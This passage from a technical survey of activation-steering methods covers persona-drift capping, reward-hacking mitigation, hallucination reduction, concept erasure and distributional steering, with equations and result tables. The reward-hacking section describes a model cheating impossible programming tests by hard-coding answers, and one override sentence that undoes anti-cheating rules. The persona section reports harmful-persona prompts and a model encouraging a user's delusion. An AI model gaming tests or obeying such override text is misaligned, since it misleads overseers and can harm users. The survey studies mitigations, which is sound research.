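where $v$ is a direction and $\tau$ a threshold. If the activation's component along $v$ is at least $\tau$, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the update raises the component to $\tau$. Despite the name, this version sets a floor, and replacing the minimum with a maximum gives a ceiling.

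Lu and colleagues present the update as a clamp and do not derive it from an optimisation problem. However, the floor $v^\top(x+\theta) \ge \tau$ is a half-space constraint with $w = -v$ and $b = -\tau$, so the projection formula gives

$$\theta = \frac{\max(0,\ \tau - v^\top x)}{\|v\|^2}\,v.$$

When $v$ has length 1, this formula is exactly the clamp, the shortest edit that reaches the floor. *DIAL* (2026), a method for adjusting how closely a model follows an instruction, uses the same one-sided formula and does describe it as a minimum-norm projection.

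The length of $v$ matters when implementing the clamp. Lu and colleagues compute the direction as a difference between two averages, which seldom has length 1. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt this direction for one model in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* and measured a length of about 23 in English. Without rescaling $v$ to length 1, the clamp would raise $v^\top x$ by more than 500 times the shortfall.

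A clamp is also safe to repeat because a second application changes nothing, as *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026) points out for speech synthesis. The clamp in that work sets the component to a target value, raising it if it is below the target and lowering it if it is above.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues developed capping to prevent persona drift, in which a chat model slips out of its usual role as a helpful assistant. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are larger than most models in steering research. Each model gave 1,200 responses as each of 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and a judge model selected the responses that were fully in character. The Assistant Axis is the model's average default activation minus the average over these characters, computed separately at each layer.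 Because this procedure trains no probe, the threshold is a raw number that can't be interpreted as a probability.

In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, activations stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when the topic was coding or writing, but moved away when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. To test whether this affects behavior, the researchers gave a model a character in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. The further the first turn had moved the model from the Assistant end, the more often it complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The correlations are only moderate because distance from the Assistant end is not the same as harmfulness. An angel and a demon were about equally far away, so a floor on the axis restricts them equally, but the model complied more often when playing the demon.

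Lu and colleagues chose the floor from the projections of 912,000 responses, in and out of character. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. Capping had a useful effect only when it covered several layers at once. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

With these settings, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, summarizes the reduction as roughly 50%. Overall performance did not fall on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without edits, such prompts had succeeded 65 to 88% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave about 26 to 35% of them working.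 The researchers also chose the layers and the percentile using these same tests, which tends to make the result look better than it would on new ones.

The researchers also tested capping by replaying users' messages from conversations word for word. In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was awakening, and the unedited model replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." With capping, it discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and did not encourage the delusion. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model recognised the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people. These are a few examples, and because the messages were fixed, the user could not react to the new answers.

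The chosen floor lies close to the default Assistant's average projection. If ordinary responses are spread evenly around that average, about half of them fall below the floor and get edited. This does not quite fit Anthropic's description of capping as a light-touch intervention that leaves most behaviour untouched, although the benchmark results suggest that the edits do little damage.

An edit can also restore the projection without restoring the behaviour. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for persona drift in long coding sessions, added a vector along the Assistant Axis at layer 32 of Qwen 3 32B. Larger doses moved the projection further back towards the Assistant end but did not restore the judged behaviour. Because the experiment used addition at a single layer, it does not contradict the results for capping at eight layers, but it does show that the position on this axis does not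 by itself determine how the model behaves.

### Capping compared with addition

Meek, Cox and colleagues (October 2026) directly compared capping with adding a fixed vector in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. Reward hacking means scoring well on a test by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose creators deliberately corrupted the tests so that no correct program could pass. The model could cheat, for instance by hard-coding the expected answers, or submit an honest program that failed. They used the original versions of the tasks to measure its capability. They ran each of the 30 tasks twice, and some runs lasted three to four hours.

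The researchers took their direction, $u$, from 24 earlier runs in which the model had cheated. A judge model labelled sentences from the cheating model's reasoning as hacking or declining to hack, and $u$ points from the declining sentences towards the hacking ones. The researchers capped the activations' component along $u$ at layer 35 for every reasoning token. One layer was enough here, unlike in the work on personas. They used a cap partly because the highest projection shortly before an action predicted cheating better than the average projection did.

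They also used gradient descent to train two vectors that make honest sentences more likely and cheating ones less likely. They trained one vector with a ceiling in place and the other with addition. The table gives percentages of 60 runs for selected settings.

| Edit | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 60 | 75 |
| Ceiling on $u$ at 0 | 10 | 67 | 75 |
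| Ceiling on $u$ at −8 | 3 | 72 | 77 |
| Ceiling on $u$ at −16 | 0 | 85 | 73 |
| Shift of −2 along $u$ | 3 | 80 | 72 |
| Shift of −6 along $u$ | 0 | 78 | 77 |
| Trained vector, ceiling at −12 | 0 | 75 | 65 |
| Trained vector, shift of 16 | 0 | 92 | 82 |
| Trained vector, shift of 20 | 0 | 95 | 72 |

Both kinds of edit nearly eliminate cheating. Their results are hard to tell apart along $u$. Addition did better with the trained vectors, but the two edits used different vectors, which may explain part of the difference. The samples are also small, so the 90% interval around a solve rate of 75% runs from 65% to 83%.

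Meek and colleagues had given three reasons to expect capping to be better: its edits are small, selective and predictable. To measure size, they divided each shift by the natural variation of activations in that direction. If an edit moves token $t$ by $c_t$ along a unit direction $v$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of unedited activations, the mean push is the average over all tokens of

$$|c_t|\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}.$$

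Tokens that the ceiling does not change count as zero. Suppose the component along $v$ has a standard deviation of 2 given the rest of the activation. Shifting every token by 4 then gives a mean push of 2, while a ceiling that shifts a quarter of the tokens by 4 gives 0.5. The square root is the same for all edits along the same direction, so their mean pushes differ only in the average size of the shifts.

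Meek and colleagues report that capping disturbs activations less than uniform addition. Small edits are meant to protect capability, but capping had no apparent advantage in solve rates, which were 72 to 77% with ceilings on $u$ and 70 to 77% with shifts along $u$.

Editing fewer tokens, as a ceiling does, gave no clear protection against side effects. The researchers checked for degenerate output on 309 everyday requests that invite a similar kind of cheating. The unedited model cheated on 42% and gave degenerate answers to 4%. With vectors trained for this task, the strictest ceiling reduced cheating to 18%, with 8% degenerate answers, while a moderate shift reduced it to 12%, with 6% degenerate. A looser ceiling kept degenerate answers at 3% but left cheating at 23%.

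Capping does make the activation more predictable, because its component along the direction cannot exceed the ceiling after the edit, whereas addition guarantees no such bound. The resulting loss of variation did no visible harm. But the rates of cheating do not show that behaviour was more predictable, and the researchers conclude that addition has similar effects and is simpler. Their finding about peaks does not favour capping either, since subtracting a constant also lowers the peaks.

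The direction also seems to capture more than honesty. Moving against $u$ takes the model partly towards activations typical of the end of its reasoning, when it is about to act. Some of the drop in cheating may come from the model giving up sooner, which counts as success when the tests are impossible. Solve rates on the original tasks stayed steady, which suggests that the model did not give up much on tasks it could do.

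Without any activation edit, a prompt with rules against cheating reduced the cheating rate to 2%. Adding one sentence from a supposed task owner, telling the model to disregard such rules, reversed most of that reduction. Meek and colleagues argue that activation edits are more robust, but they did not test the steered model with that sentence.

### Barrier steering for images

*Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* applies a lower limit to models that describe images, which sometimes mention objects that are not there. The method, BRACS, takes its constraint from the model's attention, so it needs neither labelled examples nor a probe to find the direction.

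In each attention head, the current token has a query vector and every earlier token has a key vector. The inner product of the two determines how strongly the current token attends to the earlier one. The image occupies a set of tokens, $I$, at the start of the prompt, and the model stores their keys before it writes anything. BRACS averages the raw attention scores over the $H$ heads of a layer and over the image tokens:

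$$a(x) = \frac{1}{H\,|I|\,\sqrt{d}} \sum_{m=1}^{H} \sum_{j \in I} (W_m x)^\top k_m(j).$$

Here $W_m$ turns the activation into head $m$'s query, $k_m(j)$ is the stored key of image token $j$, and $d$ is the dimension of each key. In 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, about 28% of the object words in the lowest-scoring ninth named objects that were not in the image, compared with 9 to 12% among words with higher scores.

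BRACS then requires the score to reach a threshold, $\tau$, and solves a quadratic program:

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a(x) + g^\top\theta \ge \tau,$$

$$g = \frac{1}{H\,|I|\,\sqrt{d}} \sum_{m=1}^{H} W_m^\top \sum_{j \in I} k_m(j).$$

The solution is again the half-space projection, with $g$ as the direction:

$$\theta^* = \frac{\max(0,\ \tau - a(x))}{\|g\|^2}\,g.$$

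If the score is −5.6, the threshold is −5 and $g$ has length 0.2, the edit has length $0.6/0.2 = 3$.

The constraint is a first-order expansion of the score around the current activation. The expansion is exact because the image's keys are fixed and the score is linear in $x$. This requires using the scores before the softmax, the non-linear step that turns them into attention weights, and it requires the query to be exactly $W_m x$. Models of this family normalise the residual stream before computing queries, and normalisation is not linear, so an edit made before that step may miss the threshold slightly.

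BRACS recomputes the score and its gradient at each new token. By the formula, however, $g$ contains only weights and stored keys, so it changes with the image but stays the same throughout a caption. Only the size of the edit varies from token to token.

The method edits a token's activation before the layer computes its queries, keys and values, so later tokens also attend to the edited version. On 500 images, this reduced the share of captions that mentioned at least one object not in the image from 47.4% to 39.6%. Editing only the query reduced it to 45.6%.

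The main caption test used another 500 images with LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat. When the models always chose the most likely next token, BRACS lowered the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image from 47.8% to 40.0% for LLaVA and from 46.6% to 40.8% for Qwen. The captions still mentioned nearly as many of the objects that were present, or more, so the improvement did not come from saying less. Another method, SPIN, lowered the share to 31.0% on Qwen but missed more of the objects present. BRACS ran at 80% of the unedited model's speed.

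POPE is a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. With BRACS, LLaVA's F1 score, which combines the precision and recall of its "yes" answers, rose from 83.6 to 86.4. On the hardest set of questions, about objects that often appear together, it rose only from 82.1 to 83.0. Half of these questions concern absent objects, so both error rates can be calculated from the published accuracy and F1. The scores imply that LLaVA missed 20% of the objects that were present, down from 25%, but wrongly confirmed 13% of the absent ones, up from 8%. The other two sets show the same pattern. BRACS improves LLaVA's POPE score by making the model say "yes" more often, which increases the false confirmations it was meant to prevent. The evidence that BRACS reduces hallucination comes mainly from the captions.

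General ability held up on most benchmarks, but scores on open-ended questions about images fell from 58.2 to 54.8 for LLaVA and from 65.5 to 62.8 for Qwen. BRACS is also less selective than its design suggests. On 500 POPE questions, it edited an average of 13.5 of the 16 layers it controlled.

### Setting the threshold

If the floor is too low, no activation falls below it, so the multiplier is zero and the model runs unedited. A floor set too high raises every activation to the same component along the direction, which removes any information carried by differences in that component. When the floor is on a probe's probability, users have some idea of where to start. But the projections and attention scores used here have no natural scale, so researchers have to find the threshold by trial and error.

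The threshold for BRACS was chosen on the hardest POPE questions, which are also among the test questions. LLaVA's F1 was 83.0 at the chosen threshold of −5, but 81.6 at −6 and 81.4 at −3, both below the unedited model's 82.1. At −6, the model's errors were almost the same as without edits, while at −3 it wrongly said that about 29% of absent objects were present, more than three times as many as the unedited model. Qwen was less sensitive to the threshold and stayed above its unedited score at every value from −8 to −4. With 3,000 questions, the standard error of an accuracy is about 0.7 percentage points, so the small drop at −6 and much of the gain at −5 may be due to chance.

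A threshold that suits one kind of text may not suit another. Meek and colleagues found that activations were distributed differently on everyday requests than on programming tasks, so they set aside 91 of their 400 prompts to choose new settings. Addition also needed new settings, with a shift along $u$ of 24, up from at most 8.

Language can cause a larger mismatch. Yoo and colleagues measured the default state of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages against the floor that Lu and colleagues had set with English text. Only English was above it. In the other 30 languages, capping would edit the model's ordinary behaviour, and the edits would generally be largest in the languages with the least text on the web. The axis also differs between languages, with a cosine similarity to the English axis (1 for identical directions) ranging from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Yoo and colleagues did not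 generate text with the cap in these languages, so the effect on answers is unknown, but they suggest a separate threshold for each language.

*DIAL* trains a small network to set the threshold instead of searching for one. At every token, the network predicts a direction and a threshold from the instruction, the recent text and the user's chosen level of adherence to the instruction. It learns to do this by imitating the model's own predictions with the instruction's influence weakened or strengthened. The user no longer sets the limit on the activation directly.

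## Constraints on whole distributions: LEACE, affine steering and RADIANT

LiSeCo, capping and barrier steering test each activation and edit it only if it breaks a limit. A condition can also apply to a whole population of activations, such as all those a model computes while processing toxic comments. The condition might fix their mean, their covariance, or the share that must lie on one side of a boundary. Researchers then look for one map that meets the condition with the least average change, and apply it to every activation they edit. Because the condition applies to the population as a whole, individual activations can still end up in the wrong place.

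All the maps in this section are affine, which means that they multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant vector.

### Erasing a concept with LEACE

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest edit that removes a concept, such as gender, from a set of activations. They count a concept as removed when, for any convex loss function, no linear predictor of it achieves a lower average loss than a constant guess. They proved that this property, called linear guardedness, holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation, and that this is equivalent to zero covariance between the activations and the labels.

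Equal means are enough because a linear predictor's average output on a class depends only on the mean of that class. The predictor's average output is therefore the same for every class, and with a convex loss, variation around that average cannot reduce the expected loss.

With $x$ for the activation, $z$ for the label and $r$ for the affine map, the problem is

$$\min_r\ \mathbb{E}\,\|r(x) - x\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(r(x), z) = 0,$$

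and the solution is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean and $W$ is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. $P$ projects onto the whitened directions that vary with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening.

For a yes-or-no concept the formula is simpler, and a short Lagrangian calculation yields it. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two class means and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations, which has to be invertible here. Write the map as $r(x) = \mu + R(x-\mu)$. The covariance with the label is zero exactly when $R\delta = 0$. This is one linear equation per coordinate, so the multiplier $\lambda$ is a vector. Stationarity reads $(R - I)\Sigma + \lambda\delta^\top = 0$, and substituting the result into $R\delta = 0$ fixes $\lambda$. The map is then

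$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\ \delta.$$

For a concept with two values, every LEACE edit moves along the difference between the means, by an amount that depends on the activation. LEACE therefore removes at most one whitened direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. Replacing the squared length with a weighted penalty $\theta^\top M\theta$ doesn't change the edit, because $M$ cancels. For the half-space projection, the choice of $M$ does change the direction of the edit.

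Suppose the first entry of an activation is $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the concept, plus random noise with variance 1, and the second entry is the same noise. The two classes are equally common and differ only in the mean of the first entry. Setting the first entry to zero would remove the concept, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_2, x_2)$. Because the second entry equals the noise in the first, this subtracts only the $+1$ or $-1$, and the mean squared change is 1.

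The guarantee covers only average convex loss, so a linear classifier may still predict the concept accurately. Suppose a linear score is always 0 for one class, while for the other it is $-1$ nine times out of ten and $+9$ otherwise. Both means are 0, but a cut-off at $-0.5$ would classify 95% of a balanced sample correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks examples. Nonlinear classifiers may also recover the concept, and Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can prevent this in general without destroying other information.

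The researchers tested LEACE on short biographies, using activations from BERT, a small model that encodes text instead of generating it. After the edit, logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between its hit rates for men and women shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted this classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose again to 0.158. The edited activations met the constraint exactly in both cases. LEACE makes the mean activations for men and women equal over all biographies, but this does not make them equal within a single profession such as nursing, so a classifier can still treat male and female nurses differently.

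For generative models, the researchers applied LEACE at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They fitted the maps from the first layer to the last, because an edit at one layer changes the distribution that reaches the next. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA-7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An earlier method that ignores correlations between activation entries raised the error to 3.24, presumably because it removed other useful information too. The model clearly relies on the erased information, but the researchers did not try to give the text any particular attribute.

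### From erasure to steering

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Representation Surgery* that erasing toxicity could even make a model more toxic, because a model without the concept can't distinguish toxic text from harmless text and so can't avoid it. They kept the constraint that the two groups' means must be equal, but allowed the map to change only the unwanted group. Let the unwanted group have mean $\mu_1$ and covariance $\Sigma_1$, and the desired group have mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$.

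The smallest edit that makes the means equal is then a fixed steering vector, $\mu_0 - \mu_1$. The edits must average to this vector, and their average squared length is at least the squared length of their average, with equality only when all the edits are the same. This argument justifies a fixed vector when the goal is to match means, but not when the goal is to bring each activation within a limit.

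Singh and colleagues also derived a map that matches the covariance as well as the mean, and named it MiMiC, for Minimally Modified Counterfactuals:

$$s(x) = \mu_0 + A(x - \mu_1), \qquad A = \Sigma_1^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_0\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_1^{-1/2}.$$

When each activation is a single number, $A$ is the ratio of the two standard deviations. If the unwanted group has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and the desired group has mean $-1$ and standard deviation 1, an activation at 3 moves to $-1 + (3-1)/2 = 0$. The fixed vector would move it to 1.

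The same formula gives the optimal transport map between two Gaussian distributions, meaning that of all maps from one to the other, it minimizes the average squared distance that points move. If the covariances are equal, $A$ is the identity and only the shift remains. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) therefore treats equal covariances as the hidden assumption behind steering with a difference of means. Its method, CHaRS, drops the assumption that each group forms a single cluster. According to *One Vector or Many?* (2026), CHaRS divides both sets of activations into clusters and computes a transport plan between the clusters.

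During generation, no labels show which activations belong to the unwanted group, so in the toxicity experiments Singh and colleagues edited an activation if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean. The points closer to one mean than to another form a half-space, so this is a linear test like those in the previous sections. If an activation fails the test, the map shifts it by an amount that depends on the two populations instead of moving it just to the boundary, so it may end up far past the boundary or short of it.

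On the biographies, with activations from Llama 2 7B, matching only the means reduced the gap in hit rates from 0.143 to 0.139, and matching the covariances too reduced it to 0.085. Accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of its original value. In text from GPT-2 large, a model with 774 million parameters, matching both also reduced toxicity more than matching the means alone, but at a higher perplexity. Singh and colleagues suggest that the toxicity results suffered because they fitted the maps to the last token of whole sentences and then applied them at every token.

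### Fitting maps to match distributions

MiMiC needs a full matrix at each layer it edits, which has nearly 17 million entries when an activation has 4,096 numbers. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, avoid this by treating each coordinate separately. Their method, activation transport (AcT), is the one that Cheng and Amo Alonso compared with LiSeCo. To fit its linear version, one takes the values of a coordinate on $n$ source texts and $n$ target texts, sorts both lists, and pairs the smallest with the smallest, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. A least-squares line through the pairs $(a_{(i)}, b_{(i)})$ gives the map:

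$$T(a) = \omega a + \beta, \qquad \omega = \frac{\sum_i (a_{(i)} - m_a)(b_{(i)} - m_b)}{\sum_i (a_{(i)} - m_a)^2}, \qquad \beta = m_b - \omega m_a,$$

where $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the two means. The slope equals the ratio of the standard deviations multiplied by the correlation between the sorted lists. The mapped values therefore have exactly the target's mean, but a slightly smaller spread unless the two distributions have the same shape. AcT fits the closest straight line and does not require the distributions to match. It also ignores how the coordinates vary together, which MiMiC takes into account.

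When removing an attribute, AcT leaves a value unchanged if it lies outside the range seen in the source texts, because the map is least reliable there. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) similarly uses a gate that leaves activations unchanged in regions with little data.

AcT's strength setting has a natural default of 1, which means full transport. When Rodríguez and colleagues made Gemma 2 2B write about topics such as football, the linear map worked best at a strength of about 1, a version that only shifts the mean at about 2.5, and ITI at about 5. However, matching the spread as well as the mean made no visible difference to toxicity. The linear map cut Gemma's share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.56%, and the shift alone cut it to 0.54%. The results on Llama 3 8B were just as close. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, the linear map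 beat the shift by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the scoring rule.

Another problem, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) sets out, is that AcT and its successor LinEAS fit the map to averages of each coordinate over all the tokens of a text, but the model applies it to single tokens. These averages usually vary less than single tokens do, so matching the averages well does not ensure that the edited tokens resemble tokens from the target texts.

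AcT fits its maps one layer at a time, as concept scrubbing does, without accounting for how an early map affects later layers. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) trained all the maps together with gradient descent. Their method, LinEAS, minimises the squared distance between the sorted source and target values, summed over every coordinate and layer. An optional penalty favours maps that leave most coordinates unchanged. The researchers fitted the maps on only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, then measured the percentage of toxic responses to prompts designed to provoke them.

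| Model | Unedited | ITI | Linear-AcT | LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 23.1 | 18.2 | 13.9 | 12.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 18.6 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 12.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 25.2 | 20.7 | 16.0 | 15.4 |

LinEAS's lead over Linear-AcT is large compared with the variation between runs only on Gemma, where LinEAS had twice as many parameters. Training LinEAS jointly took 564 seconds, compared with 16 for Linear-AcT. Joint training has clearer benefits for sparse editing and for combining maps. With the penalty, LinEAS edited about 1% of the coordinates in Qwen 7B and reduced toxicity about as much as when it edited all of them, with slightly better perplexity and general knowledge. When the researchers applied maps for two topics in succession, both topics appeared in 19% of the texts with LinEAS, compared with 1.3% with Linear-AcT.

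### RADIANT's probes

AcT and MiMiC try to match the distribution of activations from desirable texts. *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RADIANT (Risk-Aware Distributional Intervention Policies for Language Models' Activations), which instead looks for the nearest distribution that a probe would classify as desirable. Like ITI, RADIANT edits the outputs of attention heads, but only in one layer. ITI edits heads in several layers, so its edits in early layers change the inputs to its probes in later layers.

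The researchers first train a linear probe on every head, with label 1 for undesirable texts and 0 for desirable ones. They distinguish two kinds of error. A false negative lets an undesirable text through, while a false positive leads to an edit of a text that needed none. With $p(x)$ for the probe's probability that a text is undesirable, and $N_0$ and $N_1$ for the numbers of desirable and undesirable texts, the training loss is

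$$\frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=0} p(x_i)\ +\ \alpha\,\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\big(1 - p(x_i)\big).$$

The sums are smooth versions of the false-positive and false-negative rates, and a larger $\alpha$ penalizes missed texts more heavily. Each layer then flags a text if enough of its heads flag it, and the researchers choose the layer that does this most reliably. During generation, RADIANT edits a head only if both the chosen layer and the head's own probe flag the activation.

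The researchers set $\alpha$ to 2.5 for most experiments. On LLaMA-7B, the probes at this setting missed almost no false answers in the validation data, but they flagged 78% of the true ones on average. With $\alpha$ at 1, both error rates were 32%. Setting $\alpha$ to 2.5 therefore removes most of the selectivity that the two checks seem to provide.

### The chance constraint

RADIANT's main condition is a chance constraint, which requires something to hold with at least a given probability. Let $\hat P$ be the distribution of the activations that a head's probe flags, and let $Q$ be their distribution after the edit. The researchers want $Q$ to be as close to $\hat P$ as possible while the probe accepts at least a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the edited activations:

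$$\min\ \varphi(\hat P, Q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q\big(w^\top x + c < 0\big) \ge 1 - \gamma.$$

Here $\varphi$ measures the difference between two distributions, and $\gamma$ is the tolerated failure rate, which must be below one half.

In general this problem is hard, so the researchers assume that both distributions are Gaussian. Let $\hat P$ have mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$, and let $Q$ have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The probe's output on edited activations is then Gaussian too, with mean $w^\top\mu + c$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$. It is negative with the required probability if its mean lies far enough below zero, measured in standard deviations:

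$$w^\top\mu + c + \Gamma\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}\ \le\ 0, \qquad \Gamma = \Phi^{-1}(1-\gamma),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution. For a probability of 95%, $\Gamma$ is 1.645.

For $\varphi$, the researchers add the squared distance between the means to the squared difference between the square roots of the covariance matrices. Writing $S$ for $\Sigma^{1/2}$ makes the whole problem convex:

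$$\min_{\mu,\,S,\,t}\ \|\mu - \hat\mu\|^2 + \|S - \hat\Sigma^{1/2}\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^\top\mu + c + \Gamma t \le 0, \quad \|Sw\| \le t, \quad S \succeq 0.$$

The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, whose square is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The last condition says that $S$ has no negative eigenvalues, which makes this a semidefinite program, a standard type of convex problem. A numerical solver finds the best $\mu^*$ and $S^*$, and the edit is

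$$x \mapsto \mu^* + G(x - \hat\mu), \qquad G = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\hat\Sigma^{1/2}(S^*)^2\hat\Sigma^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

RADIANT uses the same formula as MiMiC but computes the target's mean and covariance from the constraint, whereas MiMiC takes them from desirable texts.

The Gaussian assumption cannot hold exactly, because $\hat P$ is fitted only to activations that the probe classifies as undesirable. The probe's outputs on these activations are cut off at zero, the decision boundary, so they do not follow a Gaussian distribution.

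### Why the cheapest solution collapses

An example with one number per activation shows what the program does if nothing else restrains it. Suppose that the flagged activations have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and that 95% of the edited ones must fall below 0. With $m$ and $s$ for the new mean and standard deviation, the problem is

$$\min\ (m-1)^2 + (s-1)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad m + 1.645\,s \le 0, \quad s \ge 0.$$

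The solution is $m = 0$ and $s = 0$, with an objective value of 2. Every activation moves to the same point on the boundary, because reducing the spread increases the objective less than moving the whole distribution does. In this example, the collapse happens whenever the required probability exceeds 84%.

With many dimensions, only the spread along the probe direction has to disappear. If the activations vary equally in all directions, the collapsed solution moves each one to the nearest point on the probe's boundary, where the probe is least certain. The half-space projection does the same to activations that violate its constraint.

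To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues add a lower bound, $S \succeq \hat\Sigma_0^{1/2}$, where $\hat\Sigma_0$ is the covariance of desirable activations. If the bound in the example is 1, the standard deviation stays at 1 and the mean has to move to $-1.645$. The edit becomes a fixed shift of $-2.645$, which raises the cost to about 7 but keeps the edited activations as varied as before.

In this example, the half-space projection would leave no activation above 0. Its average squared change would be about 1.9, less than the shift's, because it doesn't touch activations already below the boundary. The shift leaves 5% of the activations above the boundary and moves others much further than necessary. The shift would be preferable only if the variation along the probe direction matters to the text, or if the model behaves better when its activations lie well inside the desirable region.

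### A probability used as a strength setting

In practice, the researchers treat $\Gamma$ as a free setting rather than choosing a failure rate. They search over values from 5 to 20 and use 15 for most models. If the Gaussian assumption held, 15 would correspond to a failure probability of about $4 \times 10^{-51}$, which is too small for any dataset to confirm. The table shows their results for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA. "True" and "Informative" are the percentages of answers that two judge models rated as such, and True*Info is the product of the two shares.

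| $\Gamma$ | Implied failure probability | True | Informative | True*Info |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 22.2 | 95.5 | 21.15 |
| 5 | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 28.4 | 92.0 | 26.14 |
| 10 | $8 \times 10^{-24}$ | 36.1 | 91.5 | 33.04 |
| 15 | $4 \times 10^{-51}$ | 44.5 | 90.8 | 40.36 |
| 20 | $3 \times 10^{-89}$ | 43.5 | 84.2 | 36.59 |

Raising the setting above 5 moves the edited activations deeper into the region the probe accepts, and the share of true answers rises from 28% to 44%. Crossing the probe's boundary does not explain this gain, because at 5 the probe should already accept all but three in ten million edited activations. At 20, the answers become less informative. The setting therefore behaves like a steering strength, and the researchers also attribute the gains to how deep the edited activations lie.

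A large $\Gamma$ offers some protection against errors in the Gaussian assumption. By Cantelli's inequality, at most a fraction $1/(1+\Gamma^2)$ of any distribution lies $\Gamma$ or more standard deviations above its mean. With $\Gamma = 15$, the failure rate is at most 0.44% whatever the shape of the distribution, provided that the mean and covariance are right. With $\Gamma = 1.645$, the inequality guarantees only a failure rate below 27%, compared with the nominal 5%. Both bounds apply only to the output of one head's probe, and how that output is related to whether the finished answer is true is a separate question.

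### Results on truthfulness

On LLaMA-7B, RADIANT raised True*Info from 21.15 to 40.36, while ITI reached 26.52. The next-best activation edit, LITO, scored 39.08, but it takes more computation because it generates answers at several steering strengths and selects one. RADIANT's lead over ITI was smaller on newer or larger models. RADIANT scored 37.8 and ITI 35.9 on Llama 3 8B, and they scored 63.7 and 57.0 on Llama 2 13B chat. Nguyen and colleagues also compared RADIANT with few-shot prompting and fine-tuned models.

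They then exchanged parts of RADIANT and ITI on LLaMA-7B to find out where the gain comes from.

| Probes and choice of heads | Edit | True*Info |
|---|---|---|
| ITI | ITI | 26.52 |
| RADIANT | ITI | 26.88 |
| ITI | RADIANT | 36.66 |
| RADIANT, ordinary cross-entropy loss | RADIANT | 30.36 |
| RADIANT, weighted log loss | RADIANT | 37.64 |
| RADIANT | RADIANT | 40.36 |

Most of the improvement comes from the edit, since RADIANT's choice of heads hardly helps ITI. The probe loss also matters, mainly because it penalises missed texts more heavily. A conventional log loss with similar weights recovers most of the difference between 30.36 and 40.36. These weights make the probes flag more activations, so part of the gain may come from editing more often.

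The comparison with ITI is not quite even, because Nguyen and colleagues searched for the best settings of their own method but took ITI's settings from its original paper. They describe the scores from their search over $\alpha$ as validation scores, but the scores for the chosen setting and the unedited model are identical to those in the main results. The figure of 40.36 may therefore come from the same data they used to choose the settings.

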